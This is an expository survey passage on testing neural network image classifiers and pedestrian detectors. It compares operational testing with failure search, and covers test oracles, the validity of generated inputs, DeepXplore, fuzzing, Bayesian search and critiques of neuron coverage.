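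Suppose the search spends one test on each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. It then has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for operational testing, and it leaves a lower expected failure rate (0.0124 compared with 0.0144). But it is less likely to meet the target (4.1% compared with 5.8%), because it tests the large region only once and rarely finds all five small ones. Its chance of meeting the target would rise to 18% if it had a 70% chance of hitting each small region, and to 100% if it were certain to hit each one.

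Developers also do not know which failure regions their system has. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, therefore modelled a population of programs that the same development process might have produced. Each program could contain up to ten large regions (failure rate 0.002, each present with probability 10%) and up to twenty small ones (failure rate 0.00002, each present with probability 90%). The search hit each region in a program, whether large or small, at a rate of 0.000135 per test.

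After 16,384 tests, both methods had reduced the average failure rate from 0.00236 to 0.000259, but about 10% of the programs tested by the search still had a large region, compared with practically none of the others. After twice as many tests, the search's average failure rate was less than a sixth of the other method's, though 1.2% of its programs still had a large region. Pizza and Strigini conjecture from a few examples that operational testing may be preferable where predictable quality matters most.

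In the long run, the search does better than operational testing in Pizza and Strigini's example, but worse in the example with 20 regions. After enough tests, a method's sum depends mostly on the region it is worst at finding. The search hits even the small regions about seven times as often as operational testing does in Pizza and Strigini's example, but only 1/200 as often in the other. A developer who knew the detection rates could work out which case applied, but would need to know the regions to know the rates.

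### Very reliable systems

If a system already fails very rarely, operational testing has little chance of improving it. Suppose the detector's only remaining fault affects 1 frame in 100 million. Testing a million random frames would give a 1% chance of seeing it. A search with a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it on each test would almost certainly find it within 10,000 tests. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only failure search offers any hope of improving such a system further, though it may still fail because the tester may be looking in the wrong places.

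Search testing cannot demonstrate the improvement, however. Suppose the developers fix the fault and run another 10,000 search tests without a failure. That result could mean that no failure regions are left, or that several are left and the search is bad at finding them. To tell which, the developers would need to know the detection rates of regions that nobody has found. Operational testing does not require this, because each region's detection rate is its failure rate, so a run without failures is direct evidence that the total failure rate is low. But by the 3/n bound, the developers would need 300 million independent frames without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 100 million. Frankl and colleagues therefore hold that only an infeasible amount of operational testing could show that such a system is as reliable as its makers intend.

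The developers also cannot combine test results from before and after a fix. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, explain that where the requirements are very strict, testing has to restart from scratch after every change. Fixing bugs makes programs more reliable on average, but nobody can be sure that a particular fix has done so. Restarting the tests each time is a heavy burden for developers who retrain a network every few weeks.

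### How well the assumptions fit neural networks

In the model, testers notice every failure because their oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right, is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini consider this assumption reasonable for a few tests that a person checks one by one, but not for thousands or millions, which have to be checked automatically.

If an oracle recognises a wrong output with probability c, each detection rate dᵢ falls to c·dᵢ, and in operational testing each qᵢ falls to c·qᵢ. When c is the same for every region, this has about the same effect as running fewer tests. Missed failures also weaken claims about reliability. If the oracle recognises only half of the wrong outputs, the true failure rate may be twice the bound that a run with no detected failures seems to support.

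The problem is worse if the oracle cannot detect failures in particular regions. For example, if the testers count a failure only when two pedestrian detectors disagree, and both detectors miss the people carrying boards, c is zero for that region.

Some oracles also report false failures. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* counts a failure whenever the network labels an altered image differently from the original, and it states that this tests stability rather than correctness. If the network had mislabelled the original, an alteration that led it to the right label would count as a failure.

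The model also assumes that the failure regions are separate and that any tester who sees a given failure makes the same fix. Frankl and colleagues doubted this even for ordinary programs. They avoided the word "fault" because programmers can correct the same wrong outputs in endlessly many ways, and they defined a failure region by the failures a change removes. That definition suits neural networks fairly well, since a network has no faulty line of code. But testers usually fix a network by retraining it on the failures, so the fix depends on which failures they collected. For example, retraining on twenty staged photographs from a car park may produce a different network from retraining on twenty frames recorded on the road.

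Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on 85% of the errors in one cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. Averaged over three clusters for each of four datasets, accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the held-out errors and by 16 to 32 points on the other clusters. They conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault, and the gap partly supports this. But the retraining left some errors in the cluster uncorrected and corrected some in other clusters, so the regions are less separate than the model requires.

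The assumption that a fix adds no new failures fits least well. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a malware detector on inputs that DSA had selected from collections of 2018 and 2019 Android apps, its accuracy on the remaining apps fell by 23 and 28 points, respectively. The detector had misclassified every input that DSA selected from the 2019 collection. Retraining on randomly selected apps raised accuracy by less than one point in both cases. These were the worst results in the study, and retraining on errors often helps, but they show that a method can be excellent at finding failures and still select bad inputs for fixing them.

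In the debugger's nightmare, fixing failures wastes effort, but it does harm if the fixes introduce new failures. In the dusk example, each obscure region has a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. If each round of retraining fixes one region but adds new failures at a rate of 1 in a million, the detector gets worse with every round.

### When failures differ in cost

Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a failure region only by how often it causes a failure. They note that the consequences can vary greatly in practice, and that one could apply their results separately to failures of each level of severity. Another way is to give each region a cost cᵢ per failure and calculate the expected loss:

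$$E(\text{loss})=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,q_i(1-d_i)^T$$

For operational testing, the factor in brackets is still (1 − qᵢ). The cost changes how much a region matters but not how often a random test lands in it, so operational testing no longer tends to find the most important regions first.

Suppose a detector has two failure regions. One causes false alarms in 1 frame in 1,000, each with a loss of 1 unit. The other, the board-carriers, causes failures in 1 frame in 10,000, each with a loss of 100 units. After 1,000 operational tests, the expected failure rate falls by 58% but the expected loss by only 14%, because most of the improvement comes from fixing false alarms. A search that finds the board-carriers once in 100 tests and never finds the false alarms would, in the same number of tests, reduce the failure rate by 9% and the expected loss by 91%.

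This is a much better argument for failure search in safety-critical systems than the number of failures found. The argument holds only if the search concentrates on dangerous failures, which requires some idea of what they look like. The rule for dividing a search's effort still applies, with cᵢqᵢ in place of qᵢ, so a rare region may now warrant the higher detection rate if its failures are severe enough.

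### Where an accuracy benchmark fits

An accuracy benchmark also draws its inputs from some distribution, in which an input falls in region i with probability bᵢ. The benchmark is a form of operational testing only if this distribution is the operational profile, so that every bᵢ equals qᵢ. Public benchmarks seldom meet this condition because their makers collected the images without a particular product in mind. Zhao and colleagues add that the profile may change after deployment, so a test set that once matched it can go out of date.

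A benchmark serves as a failure search only if somebody chose its inputs for their difficulty. If a dangerous region is rarer in the benchmark than in ordinary driving (bᵢ < qᵢ), the benchmark is worse at finding that region than random driving.

Reusing a fixed test set also makes developers more likely to miss rare cases. If they test ten successive versions of the detector on the same 10,000 frames, the chance that they never test it on a board-carrier stays at 37%. If they drew a fresh sample for each version, that chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

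| | Accuracy benchmark | Operational testing | Failure search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | A fixed, labelled collection | Random draws from the operational profile | Wherever the tester expects failures |
| Chance that one test hits region i | bᵢ, which depends on how people made the collection | qᵢ, the region's failure rate | dᵢ, usually unknown |
| What the share of failures estimates | The error rate on similar inputs | The failure rate in use | Neither, without a correction |
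| Main use | Comparing networks | Judging whether a system is reliable enough | Finding failures to fix |

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes testers as having either tests that expose failures but do not represent use, or representative tests that expose few failures. It proposes a sampling method, DeepEST, for pursuing both aims at once. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a method can do well at one aim and badly at the other. Averaged over 22 classification settings, DSA found 105 errors in 125 inputs, and random selection found about 16. But when the share of correct answers among the selected inputs was used to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole collection, the estimate was off by an average of 73 percentage points for DSA and 2 for random selection. These errors are relative to accuracy on collections that the researchers assembled themselves, often from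 equal numbers of ordinary and altered inputs, not to accuracy measured in use.

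## Deciding that an output is wrong and an input is realistic

Every image in a benchmark comes with a label, so a program can mark the network's answers, but a search creates new images that nobody has labelled. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) made 25 altered versions of a starting image at a time, for up to 250 rounds or until the classifier failed. One starting image can therefore produce up to 6,250 new ones, which is more than anyone is going to label. The search needs an automatic oracle instead, and the oracle's mistakes lead to errors in the list of failures.

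### Oracles and what they miss

The easiest oracle to obtain is a second network that does the same job. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, comparing their outputs would reveal 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the first detector missed. But developers often train such networks on similar pictures, so their misses can overlap. If half of the misses are common to both, the comparison reveals only 50 in 100. It also raises false alarms, because when the two disagree, the network under test may be right.

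A tester can also compare a network's answers on an image and on an altered copy of it. For a network that steers a car, light fog should barely change the steering angle, since the road still bends the same way. The tester adds artificial fog to an image x to make a copy x′, and checks that

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le\varepsilon$$

where s is the steering angle the network chooses and ε is a tolerance. Software testers call a rule like this a metamorphic relation. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, a network that steers 5 degrees left on the clear image and 6 degrees left in fog passes, while one that swings to 12 degrees fails. Nobody has to know the correct angle. But this also means that if the bend requires 15 degrees, a network that steers 5 degrees on both images still passes.

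The relation itself may also be wrong. For example, a test may assume that mirroring an image should reverse the steering angle, but mirroring also puts traffic on the wrong side of the road, so a network trained in one country might reasonably not simply reverse the angle.

In a simulator, the program that draws the scene knows where every object is. It can detect a collision or measure the distance to a pedestrian without any labels. However, it only checks the requirements that somebody has written down. Waymo knew of no collisions when its cars were driving past stopped school buses, so an oracle that looked only for collisions would have passed them all. An oracle of this kind can also blame the car for a crash that no driver could have avoided, such as when a simulated pedestrian steps out five metres in front of a car at 50 km/h. (Whether a failure in simulation would also happen on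 the road is a separate question.)

People can label the new images, but this can be expensive. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, paid about $2 for a survey of 23 questions, or roughly 9 cents a question. At that rate, two opinions on each of 6,250 images would cost about $1,100, and a search with a hundred starting images could cost a hundred times as much. Researchers therefore usually show people only the failures reported by an automatic oracle. This removes false alarms, but people never see the failures that the oracle missed.

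People also disagree with each other. Weissl and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The result was about 0.34, which researchers conventionally call "fair".

Finally, a large AI model that accepts images can act as the judge. Asking it what an image contains is another way of comparing two networks, except that the second is stronger. This method has the same weakness, because the tester won't catch the detector's failure to recognise a person behind a board if the judge misses the person too.

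Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector use the rule that fog must not change its answer. This rule can lead to both kinds of error. In one frame, a pedestrian stands 80 metres away. The detector finds the pedestrian in the clear version but not in the foggy one, so the oracle reports a failure. This is a false alarm, because the artificial fog is so thick that the pedestrian is no longer visible. In another frame, the detector misses someone carrying a large board, both with and without fog. The two answers agree, so the oracle reports nothing. A label on the original frame would have revealed this fault.

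### Two tests of a generated input

Developers who receive a list of generated failures may object that the images are artefacts of the tool that no camera would ever produce. To answer this, a tester has to check whether each image belongs to the domain the network is meant for and whether the label of the image it came from still applies.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Ordinary programs often check whether their inputs are valid. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. An invalid image has no right answer, so the network's answer to it is not evidence of a fault.

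The second condition is label preservation. Most generators alter an image with a known label and keep that label for the result, on the assumption that it is still correct. If a generator alters a 5 until everyone reads it as a 1, and the network classifies it as a 1, the tool records a failure although the network is right.

An input can be valid without being realistic enough to meet the developers' objection. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered image of a dog can be recognisable as an animal but look extremely unrealistic. An image that passes both tests exposes a real error, though not necessarily a corner case.

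### How many generated failures are genuine

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and a large collection of everyday photographs (ImageNet). Two change pixels directly. DeepXplore alters the lighting or adds patches, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative image model, a network trained to produce pictures like those in its training data. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define its shape.

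Each tool generated 100 images for each of the two digit tasks, always starting from the digit 5. Every tool except DeepJanus, which cannot generate pizzas, also produced 20 pizza images for ImageNet. The classifier had given every image a label other than the expected one. Two people then labelled each image or marked it as not belonging to the domain, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In all, 220 people took part through a crowdsourcing site after passing an attention check.

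| Generator | Valid digits | Valid house numbers | Valid pizzas | Digits with label kept | House numbers with label kept | Pizzas with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 77% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 60% | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 100% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 61% | – | 93% | 9% | – |

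The last three columns are shares of the valid images only. On house numbers, about 90% of Sinvad's images were valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of its reported failures were genuine. The objection about artefacts is largely justified for Sinvad on house numbers, but much less so for DLFuzz on digits.

The figures for house numbers are uncertain. The two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of each tool's images, and the rest, which were discarded, were presumably the hardest to read. The original photographs are also blurry, at 32 by 32 pixels, and may show parts of neighbouring digits, so they may account for some of the lost labels. The pizza results are based on at most 20 images per tool.

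### Checking validity automatically

Several automatic checks use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an invalid image. Riccio and Tonella compared two such checks, DAIV and SelfOracle, with the human verdicts and found agreement on 78% of images overall.

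People accepted 75 of DeepXplore's digits and rejected 18, while DAIV rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18. Real MNIST digits have a black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, even though people can still read the digit. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including the six that people had rejected. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder had learned to rebuild almost any texture, whether or not the textures formed an object.

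Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained a network directly on the human verdicts. They compared it with older checks and with three models that accept images and text, each given a written definition of validity. DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 98% of digits, 86% of house numbers and 96% of ImageNet images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed on 78%, 75% and 92%. The older GPT-4o did slightly worse on all three, and LLaVA, an open model, did worse still.

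By Riccio and Tonella's counts, people had judged 459 of the 478 usable digits and 296 of the 366 usable house numbers valid. A program that called every image valid would therefore be right about 96% of the time on digits and 81% on house numbers. That is better than every check in the comparison except DeepNaqqal, even though the program would let every invalid image through. Accuracy is a poor measure here because few of the images are invalid, just as there were few pedestrians among the traffic in Tempe.

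DeepNaqqal learns from human verdicts, which take a lot of effort to collect. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) proposes a validator based on active learning, in which a program picks the images that people should label, to balance accuracy against manual effort. But a validity check does not test whether the label has changed, so an image of a 5 that has been altered into a perfect 1 still passes.

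### Staying close to the training data

A tester can restrict what the generator produces instead of filtering images afterwards. A generative image model makes each picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. Small changes to this vector can alter style, pose or colour in ways that are hard to achieve pixel by pixel, but extreme values tend to produce nonsense. Feature Perturbations keeps the model's internal values within the range observed in training. Sinvad does not, which Riccio and Tonella think is probably why it did so badly on pizzas.

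Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a restriction that a tester can adjust gradually. It moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and as ψ approaches 0 every picture approaches the average one. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 generated failures without the restriction and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while the measured diversity of the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the number of accepted images rose from 13 to 17 and diversity fell from 0.424 to 0.383. With 25 images per setting, the increase in accepted images is probably real for digits but could easily be chance for CIFAR-10.

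The loss of diversity is a serious problem when looking for corner cases, because a generator that stays near the average picture will produce few of them. If the training data contain no people carrying boards, a generative model trained on the same data has little basis for drawing one, and an autoencoder may reject a real photograph of one as unfamiliar.

### Newer generative models

Image generators have improved greatly on the tools in Riccio and Tonella's study. The newest tests use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing random noise step by step. In a 2024 comparison, Maryam and colleagues applied one search method to a diffusion model and two older kinds of generator, and 364 people judged the results.

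With the larger of two step sizes, the diffusion model caused 73 failures on pizzas, of which 63 passed both tests. A smaller share passed on the other tasks: 46 of 87 for teddy bears, 37 of 87 for CIFAR-10 images, 12 of 87 for handwritten digits and 4 of 95 for house numbers. These figures are conservative, because an image counted only if both assessors accepted it as valid.

On house numbers, the diffusion model produced the most failures but the fewest genuine ones. A generative adversarial network, an older design trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, caused 83 failures, of which 15 were genuine. Ranking the two by total failures would have wrongly placed the diffusion model first.

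HyNeA, the generator that Weissl and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses a diffusion model but searches differently. It generates an ordinary picture, then adjusts a small added network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalizing changes to the picture's pixels. Annotators judged that 79% of its ImageNet pictures still showed the original object, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion-based generator and 29% for Mimicry, which is based on an older kind of image model. They also rated HyNeA's pictures more realistic (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 and 0.39).

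The tool's own developers ran this small study. It had 20 usable survey responses and covered the earlier diffusion-based generator on only two of the ten kinds of object. Even so, a developer who received a list of HyNeA's failures would have to discard about one in five.

### The price of strict limits

The simplest way to protect the label is to allow only tiny changes. A common limit restricts how far any single pixel may move:

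$$\max_i |x_i-x'_i|\le\varepsilon$$

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the brightness of pixel i before and after the change. With ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice any difference, and a clear picture of a pedestrian remains one.

The same limit rules out most of the changes that occur on a road. A cloud that dims the scene by a fifth moves a white pixel from 1.0 to 0.8, nearly seven times as far as the limit allows. Vekariya and colleagues warn that strict limits of this type may exclude changes in lighting, weather effects, motion blur and sensor noise, so their fuzzer permits larger alterations. No sequence of changes within the limit can put a large board in front of a pedestrian, so a search of this kind can find the detector's fault only if somebody has already supplied a picture of a pedestrian carrying one, and that picture would need little or no alteration to reveal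 the fault.

Larger changes reach these situations but can make the label wrong, as in the example of the pedestrian made invisible by thick fog. To reduce this risk, a tester could set the limit in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. For fog, the tester could require the pedestrian to be within the distance a person can see, which allows a large change to the image while keeping the label correct. This works for conditions that someone has thought of and can describe, but not for unexpected objects.

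Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two approaches. A generative model would produce new pictures, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel-changing tool would then look for failures close to the remaining pictures. The new pictures could be quite different from the original test set, and the last step would change them too little to alter their labels. The tester would still need a correct label for each new picture before that step, and in Riccio and Tonella's results the generative models often changed the digit they started from.

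## Searching image classifiers for failures

There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit. Nearly all of them are noise, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the rest, so a search needs a way to choose its next input. Some searches use the network's weights to calculate which changes to an image would bring it closer to a failure. Others alter images more or less blindly and keep those that put the network into a state no earlier test has reached. Many of the newest searches use a second model, which either generates the images or predicts where failures lie.

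### Following the gradient

A network's scores usually change gradually as its input changes, so a program that has the weights can calculate, for every pixel, how much a given score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights, whereas a gradient search keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

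DeepXplore, the tool that made disagreement between networks a familiar sign of failure, works this way. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start with unlabelled images, which they call seeds, and several networks that do the same job. All the networks have to give a seed the same label, c. The program then picks one network, j, at random and changes the image x so as to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

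where F_k(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to label c. The first term favours changes that keep the other networks at their original answer. The second favours changes that lower network j's score for that answer, and a larger λ₁ gives this more weight. In the third term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n, one of the network's small computing units, which no test has activated so far. Pei and colleagues added this term, with weight λ₂, because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding versions of the same fault.

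Suppose three pedestrian detectors, A, B and C, give a frame of someone standing at the kerb "pedestrian" scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. The program picks C. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, and a neuron whose output is 0, the objective starts at 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.90 + 0 = 0.98. The tester has allowed only changes in lighting, so every pixel must change by the same amount. The program averages the gradient over all pixels, gets a negative number, and darkens the frame by one step.

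After several such steps the scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.45, the neuron's output is 0.3, and the objective has risen to 1.36. C now answers "no pedestrian" while A and B still find one. The program saves the darker frame, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. It stops when the saved frames have activated as large a share of the neurons as the tester asked for. (Instead of a lighting change, a tester can allow one small rectangle over part of the picture, or several tiny black ones that imitate dirt on the lens.)

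In 2017 Pei and colleagues ran the program on 15 networks, three for each of five collections: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs per network, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, and at least 1,969 for each ImageNet classifier. With the best step size, finding the first disagreement on a laptop took about a second or less for four of the collections and 7.65 seconds for the apps. In one case, a steering network modelled on Nvidia's DAVE-2 correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

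Some of the disagreements that DeepXplore finds between networks would not count as failures if the images were inspected. In Riccio and Tonella's study, only about three quarters of the digits it generated were found to be valid and to have kept their original labels.

The method needs the weights of every network, and it changes an image in small steps towards a nearby one on which the networks disagree. It also depends on the networks making different mistakes. Pei and colleagues tested this with variants of one digit classifier. When the training sets of two variants differed by one image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000.

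Shared mistakes can even make a correct detector look wrong. If all three detectors miss a person carrying a board, the program treats "no pedestrian" as the answer to preserve. If a change in lighting then leads one detector to find the person, a majority vote would count that detector as wrong.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing and does not need gradients. Vekariya and colleagues describe the version in FuzzInsight as a loop:

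1. Put the test images that the network labels correctly into a queue. These are the seeds.
2. Take an image from the queue and alter it, for example with fog, motion blur or more contrast.
3. Run the network on the altered image. If the label is now wrong, save the image as a failure and leave it out of the queue.
4. If the label is still right, check whether the image has increased coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. If it has, add it to the queue. If not, discard it.
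5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

Step 4 allows changes to accumulate. A foggy frame that the detector still gets right may produce an unusual pattern of activity inside the detector. The frame then returns to the queue, and the program may later add blur to the fog and cause a failure. The output is a list of altered images, each with a known starting image and label. In one failure found with FuzzInsight, the network classified a house number 6 as a 5 after an automatic contrast adjustment, although a person can easily read the altered image.

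The seeds and the permitted changes limit which failures the loop can find. A frame of someone behind a large board cannot serve as a seed, because the detector already gets it wrong. At best, the search could start with a frame of a person with a smaller board, whom the detector finds in good light, and show that the detector misses them at dusk. An engineer who investigated that failure might find the real fault.

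### Searching with a second model

A tester can also search the latent vectors of a generative image model instead of pixels. The search usually tries to reduce some form of margin, which is the classifier's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier fails when this margin is negative.

The search begins with a vector whose picture the classifier labels correctly, say with a margin of 0.80. It makes a batch of slightly different vectors, draws their pictures, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the vectors with the smallest margins as the starting point for the next batch. If the smallest margin falls to 0.62, then 0.35, then −0.05, the last picture is a failure. The tester needs access to the generative model and the classifier's scores, but not the classifier's weights.

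In 2026, Weissl and colleagues' HyNeA made this kind of search more directed by aiming for a wrong answer chosen in advance. On ImageNet, the share of failures that kept their label, and so were usable, was about 2.7 times as high for HyNeA as for Mimicry, which uses an older kind of image model.

The generative model is the weak point. It can generate only the kinds of images it has learned to generate, and the search cannot detect when a small step in the latent space has turned one digit into another.

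The second model can also be a statistical one that predicts test results. In Bayesian optimisation, the tester describes each test by a few numbers, such as fog density and the distance to the pedestrian. After some initial tests, a program fits a model that gives an expected margin μ(x) for every untried combination x, along with an uncertainty σ(x) that grows with the distance from earlier tests. One common rule picks the combination with the lowest value of

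$$\mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where κ sets how much the search favours unexplored conditions. Suppose κ = 2 and there are three candidates. Light fog has an expected margin of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives 0.4. Heavy fog has 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.1. Rain at night has 0.4 and 0.3, which gives −0.2. The program tests rain at night next, although it expects a smaller margin in heavy fog, because it knows so little about rain at night. It then refits the model with the new result.

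Bayesian-guided search saves the most time when each test is slow, so it saves less with image classifiers, which take only a fraction of a second per picture. Its model also assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar margins, so it predicts that a narrow failure region between two conditions the detector handled well is safe. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* applies Bayesian guidance to neural networks, but it evaluates the result partly by how many units the tests activate, and researchers have long disputed the value of that measure.

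### What coverage measures

Programmers have long recorded which lines of a program their tests execute, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion possible values, which random testing will hardly ever hit. Counting lines is useless for a neural network, however, because every image passes through the same code. Ten random inputs were enough to execute all the code in each of Pei and colleagues' 15 networks.

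They counted neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

$$NC(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \exists\,x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}\right|}{|N|}$$

where T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. (The published formula has "for all x" in place of "for at least one x", but the experiments count a neuron as soon as one test activates it.) Take a network with four neurons and three test images:

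| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Adding B changes nothing, while adding C raises coverage to 75%. With a threshold of 0.25, A and C together give 100%, so whether the testing looks complete can depend on the threshold.

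A finer version, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides each neuron's range of training outputs into k equal sections and measures the share of sections the tests reach. If every range runs from 0 to 1 and k is 2, image A reaches 4 of the 8 sections, and A and C together reach 7. Neuron boundary coverage is based instead on outputs above or below the training range.

Surprise-based criteria treat the outputs of a layer as a single list, a(x), and measure how far it lies from the lists that training images produce. The distance-based version is

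$$DSC(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

where x_a is the training image closest to x among those with the same predicted label, and x_b is the training image closest to x_a among those with a different one. Suppose x_a has the outputs (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and x_b has (0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The distance between them is 1.0. Image A is 0.5 away from x_a, so its surprise is 0.5. If B has the same two neighbours, its surprise is about 0.66.

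To turn these values into a coverage figure, the tester divides the range from 0 to some upper limit U into k equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test:

$$SC(T)=\frac{1}{k}\left|\left\{i:\ \exists\,x\in T,\ \tfrac{(i-1)U}{k}<DSC(x)\le\tfrac{iU}{k}\right\}\right|$$

With U = 2 and four buckets, A fills the first bucket and B the second, so adding B raises surprise coverage from 25% to 50%, although it added nothing to neuron coverage. A likelihood-based version replaces the distance ratio with −log f̂(x), where f̂ estimates how densely training images lie around x in the layer's outputs.

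Testers use these coverage measures to steer a search, as in DeepXplore's third term and step 4 of the fuzzing loop, and to decide when to stop, either at a target percentage or when coverage no longer rises. Steering helps if new coverage leads to new failures at least somewhat more often than chance. Deciding when to stop depends on the much stronger assumption that high coverage means few failures remain.

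Pei and colleagues' own figures are discouraging for the second use. DeepXplore needed only nine seeds and about seven seconds to reach full neuron coverage of their digit classifiers, excluding the fully connected layers, whose neurons were hard to activate. Foretellix, a maker of testing tools, pointed out in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) that a driving network that has never encountered left-hand traffic, or people painted on the side of a bus, can have 100% coverage and still be full of bugs. DeepXplore's developers replied that they completely agreed.

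The example Pei and colleagues chose to motivate the measure shows a further problem with it. They imagine a classifier of cars and faces that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "red" and "nose" are active at once. But a picture of a red car activates one of these neurons and a picture of an ordinary face activates the other, so the two pictures cover both neurons without testing the classifier on a clown.

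### The evidence against neuron coverage

The critics' main question was whether tests with higher coverage are better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage to see how the tests changed. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and added a term that favours more even activity within a layer. By varying its weight, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks (six classifiers and two that steer a car).

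The correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that caused a failure was calculated for every network with both algorithms and four thresholds, 64 combinations in all. It was strongly positive (at least 0.7) in 2 and negative in 33. As the weight on even activity rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of failures fell from 65% to 35%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the images looked natural, using two automatic measures of resemblance to real pictures. Only 1 of 64 correlations with coverage was strong and in the hoped-for direction, and 44 were in the opposite direction. In one example, they altered 30 images of each digit until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then labelled 45% of the images as an 8. Unaltered images of 8s already activate more neurons than those of other digits, so making every image more like an 8 was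 an easy way to raise coverage.

The experiment's design explains part of the fall in failures. An algorithm that has to pursue even activity as well as wrong answers will probably find fewer wrong answers, as it would with an unrelated second goal such as making the images bluer. The experiment is good evidence that maximising coverage is a poor way to generate tests, but weaker evidence about whether coverage can be used to distinguish good existing test sets from bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but do not call it useless.

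In ordinary software, tests that reach new code reveal new bugs, and fixing those bugs improves the program. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They generated many adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training set, and retrained the network. They did this ten times for each of eight image classifiers. Coverage rose with every step, but none of their eleven or so measures of resistance to attack improved steadily with it. The correlations between the coverage criteria and these measures lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

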